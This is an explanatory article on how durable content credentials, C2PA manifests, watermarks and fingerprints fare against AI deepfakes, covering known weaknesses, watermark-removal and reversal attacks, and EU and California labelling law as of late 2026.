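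Expired certificates are a particular problem for records meant to last. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Under C2PA's rules, a manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. A repository could therefore return a perfectly preserved manifest that no longer validates. Publishers can reduce this risk by obtaining a trusted timestamp before storing the manifest.

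A signature cannot cover its own timestamp, because the timestamp service dates the signature after it is finished. The researchers replaced the timestamp on one image, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. An honest service certifies only the current time, so a swap would normally make an old picture look recent, which would help someone pass off a picture of last year's flood as today's. Recovery may help here, because an attacker who can change the manifest in a file may not be able to change the copy in a well-run repository, and comparing the two would reveal the different dates. It would not help if the attacker had put the altered manifest in the repository.

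The hash can also exclude parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the hash, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later. The researchers changed the location in a photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false one. This hardly matters for a re-encoded copy, because the hash fails anyway and protects nothing in the file. It matters more for a high-confidence recovery, where a viewer may assume that a matching hash covers everything. The signature does protect a location that the signer put in the manifest itself.

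Some of this has improved. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.3 also lets a manifest state which version it follows, which could reduce contradictory results, but the statement is optional and validators can ignore it. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the researchers' concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The NSA was much less cautious when it backed Durable Content Credentials in January 2025.

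## How much do they help against AI deepfakes?

The picture of the flooded monument is about the easiest deepfake for Durable Content Credentials to handle. A cooperating generator made it, the designer added a watermark, and the person who passed it off as news only took a screenshot. If the generator had added nothing, or if that person had attacked the watermark, recovering the credentials would be harder or impossible.

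### When the generator cooperates

If a generator signs and watermarks its output and nobody attacks the watermark, recovered credentials can show viewers that AI made a picture even after a platform strips the metadata. This helps against much everyday deception, because many people who post a fake don't know about the watermark, and many who repost it believe it is real. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft expects recovery to help investigate incidents caused by hobbyists and other unsophisticated adversaries.

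Knowing where a picture came from does not undo every harm. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows that AI made it. The Microsoft researchers considered 14 kinds of risk, including harassment, blackmail and phishing, and expected metadata, watermarks or fingerprints to be of little benefit for some of them, but they do not say which. For sexual deepfakes, the EU has gone beyond labels. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban that began on 2 December 2026 on AI systems designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that can readily make them and lack reasonable safeguards.

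### When the generator adds nothing

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. They control the software around the model, so they can leave out any step that adds a credential. The resulting picture has no manifest, no watermark and no fingerprint in any repository, so a search finds nothing, as it would for most ordinary photographs.

Investigators can then try AI detectors, which look for traces that generators leave unintentionally. Microsoft estimates that its detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody tries to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors have scored below 70% on difficult tests, and deliberate attacks have cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. Microsoft also warns that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

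### Removing or forging the watermark

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks used to serve as proof of authenticity, so they had to be hard to forge, while a watermark on AI content has to be hard to remove. Durable Content Credentials need both properties because publishers put the same kind of watermark on news photographs and AI pictures.

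In a paper first released in 2023, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed mathematically that attackers can remove invisible image watermarks while leaving the picture looking much the same. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) summarise that result in *Editing Away the Evidence* and add tables on how TrustMark and other watermarks fare after AI editing. They describe the numbers in those tables as hypothetical, so the tables are not evidence about TrustMark.

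Researchers have since shown that watermark removal works in practice. *Media Integrity and Authentication* cites two studies from 2025, one on images and one on speech, in which researchers removed watermarks almost perfectly with very little loss of quality. The image attack won a removal competition. Microsoft concludes that sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust invisible watermarks, and it expects state-backed attackers to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together. Neither study gives a removal rate for the version of TrustMark that Adobe's lookup service uses, but TrustMark's code is public, which makes it easier to study than a secret watermark.

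For now, removing an invisible watermark well takes some skill, and most people who post a fake for fun will not bother. That could change if someone packages a working attack as an app, because its users would not need the skill. Visible watermarks are easier to remove, and tools for removing the one on Sora 2 videos spread across the web in October 2025, soon after OpenAI released the video generator.

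Forging a watermark is harder than removing one. Microsoft describes moving a watermark from one picture to another as difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. A forger could do this to attach a news agency's credential to a fake picture.

Susser and colleagues suggest a different use for watermarks, which is to estimate how common AI-generated content is. They compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without testing each resident. A music service could estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-generated even if some uploaders had removed the watermark, although models that don't watermark their output would make the estimate too low. This use is sensible, but it needs only a detectable signal, so it is a weak argument for storing manifests.

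### Who should be able to read the watermark?

A viewer's browser can find the flood picture's manifest only if it can read the watermark, so the watermark reader has to be available to everyone, including attackers. An attacker can use it to check whether an attempt to remove the watermark has succeeded, and try again if not. With enough results, the attacker may work out how the watermark is constructed. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. With an open-source watermark such as TrustMark, the attacker can run the reader privately, so nobody can limit the attempts or notice them.

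Microsoft discusses several defences, each with its own drawback:

- Comparing fingerprints can expose a watermark copied from another picture, but it does nothing to keep a watermark in place.
- Using several watermarks, or different secret keys, means that breaking one does not break them all. Each extra watermark costs some image quality.
- A company can switch to a new watermark after an attack, but pictures already in circulation keep the old one.
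- Limiting the reader to trusted groups, such as journalists and platforms, gives attackers less to work with. It also prevents ordinary viewers from checking a picture themselves.

The last option also conflicts with new rules in the EU and California, which call for detection tools the public can use. A company could keep the reader on its own server and limit how many pictures each person can submit, as Microsoft recommends for AI detectors. But viewers would then have to upload the pictures they want to check, which would bring back the privacy problem of Adobe's lookup service.

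### Reversal attacks

An attacker can sometimes do more harm by exploiting credentials than by removing them. Microsoft uses the term "reversal attacks" for tricks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

Accurate provenance records can still mislead viewers. Suppose a photojournalist photographs a real flood, and someone who wants to discredit the picture uses an AI editor to erase a single leaf. The editor records the AI edit and adds a watermark. If a viewer's software reports only that the picture is AI-modified, the viewer may wrongly conclude that the flood was invented.

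*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends showing viewers which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible. It also recommends that platforms let people download the full manifest. A durable credential can lead viewers to these details only if the manifest contains them and the viewer's software displays them. If a platform has re-encoded the picture, Microsoft's advice to show the public only high-confidence results could hide these details too. Tools that show near matches should at least distinguish AI-generated pictures from AI-edited ones.

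If photographers stored their own manifests in a repository that others could search, viewers might also find the original record, which would have an earlier date. Microsoft suggests this as a future possibility, since no such shared system exists yet.

The opposite attack puts a false camera credential on an AI picture. In Microsoft's example, the attacker removes the generator's manifest and watermark, then uses a certificate stolen from a device to sign a claim that a camera took the picture. The signature is intact, so the defence depends on knowing that the certificate was stolen. Microsoft wants C2PA to keep its list of trusted signers up to date and to make certificates reflect how secure each device is, so that software can warn viewers about weak ones. It also recommends protected hardware inside cameras.

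Anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a forged picture without needing a certificate, and this will fool viewers who trust the icon without clicking it.

### Real footage with a false story

Some of the most misleading images and videos involve no AI. A genuine video of last year's flood, posted as today's, could have an accurate credential showing that a camera recorded it. The credential might make the false caption more convincing.

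A recovered manifest can help if it includes a trustworthy date or place, because the viewer can compare it with the caption. But most old footage has no credential, and a correct date does not help viewers who never look at it. A date also cannot show that someone staged the scene or cut the clip just before the important moment.

Ordinary metadata makes this worse because it is unsigned, so anyone can edit it. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who changes the date on a real photograph so that an old disaster seems to be happening now. A validator that ignores unsigned metadata will not show the false date, but it cannot supply the correct date.

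### What a missing credential means

When a picture has no credential, people used to seeing AI labels may assume it is real, while people used to seeing signed photographs may assume it is fake. Assuming it is real is unsafe because open-weight models may not add a label and attackers can remove one.

How reasonable the second assumption is depends on how many genuine pictures have a credential that viewers can find. Suppose one picture in 100 is a deepfake and, to give the assumption its best chance, no deepfake has a credential:

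| Genuine pictures with a credential that viewers can find | Chance that a picture without one is a deepfake |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

While credentials are rare, it isn't safe to assume that a picture without one is fake. Even if 90% of genuine pictures had one, about ten out of every eleven pictures without one would still be real, although this figure is calculated from invented starting numbers.

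The NSA and its partner agencies caution against assuming that media without credentials is suspect, but they predict that the public may do so anyway once credentials are widespread. People can have good reasons not to sign their media, including privacy, trade secrets and equipment that doesn't support signing. Public suspicion would be especially harmful to people such as a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone, or who leaves out a credential for fear of being identified. The people responsible for the atrocity could then dismiss the video as AI-generated.

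Susser and colleagues point out that removing metadata remains worthwhile unless people treat its absence as suspicious, which is fair only if nearly everyone signs nearly everything. A watermark eases this problem because it can still reveal an AI picture's origin without casting doubt on unsigned photographs, but only if the generator added one and nobody has removed it.

Signing everything makes more sense for one speaker than for a whole society. The NSA argues that if someone consistently signs their media, it becomes harder for others to pass off a fake as theirs. If a head of government's office signs every official video, the case is close to the bottom row of the table, where a missing credential is a real warning. Durability matters here because platforms would otherwise strip the credentials from genuine videos, leaving them without credentials, just like the fakes.

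The audience has to know that the office always signs, and their software has to show who signed. The method also covers only what the office publishes. If a bystander records the same politician saying something embarrassing, the missing credential proves nothing, but the politician could still cite it as a reason to doubt the recording. The agencies use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get from general distrust.

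### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU and California both now have laws on marking AI content, with duties that start at different times:

| Start | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New generative AI systems must mark their output and make it detectable. Professional users must label deepfakes. |
| August 2026 | California | Generative AI providers must add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a public detection tool. |
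| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before August. |
| January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect, keep and display provenance data where feasible. |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must make their watermark readers interoperable. |
| January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and recorders must offer users the option of adding provenance data. |

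The California dates come from Microsoft's study, which described the law in January 2026 as still undergoing amendment.

In the EU, the duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but does not name a technique. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), providers must also offer a means of detection. Breaking the marking rule can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

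The European Commission sets out the details in its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signatories must use at least two machine-readable techniques, with exceptions such as plain text, according to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). IPTC (2026) identifies these techniques as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and says that only C2PA currently fits the code's description of the metadata. Fingerprinting is optional. Companies that do not sign the code must show that their own measures are adequate, so layered marking is the easiest way to comply but is not strictly required by law.

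The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to IPTC's description, the code does not require a manifest repository. A company could therefore sign its metadata and add a watermark that carries only the label "made with AI", without making its credentials durable.

The EU rules also leave gaps that matter for deepfakes. Open-source AI systems must comply, but under the European Commission's guidelines a model published on its own does not have to. Private individuals who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it at home may therefore produce a deepfake that Article 50 required nobody to mark or label. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for stronger rules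 on open-weight models in its comments on a draft of the code. It also asked for clearer privacy rules for signed metadata, because it did not think data protection law was sufficient. The final code discourages including private information but still relies on that law when a user asks to include it.

California's law goes further in two respects. From January 2027, websites that host generative AI systems must not knowingly offer any that fail to add lasting disclosures, a rule that could apply to some open-weight models. The law's duty on platforms also addresses the metadata stripping that made durable credentials necessary. Microsoft worries that platforms may display unsigned metadata too, because the law covers data in any widely adopted format from an established standards body. Viewers could then see a forged date that the platform appears to endorse.

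The law does not explicitly require both metadata and a watermark, but it requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that metadata alone could hardly meet. Microsoft objects that this is not technically feasible, since novices can remove visible marks and experts can remove invisible ones. Microsoft has to comply with the law and so has an interest in a looser standard, but the removal studies support its claim that the marks can be removed. The requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret that phrase. The EU code appears to be less strict. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, lists an invisible watermark that is "difficult to remove" among the kinds of marking that signatories may adopt.
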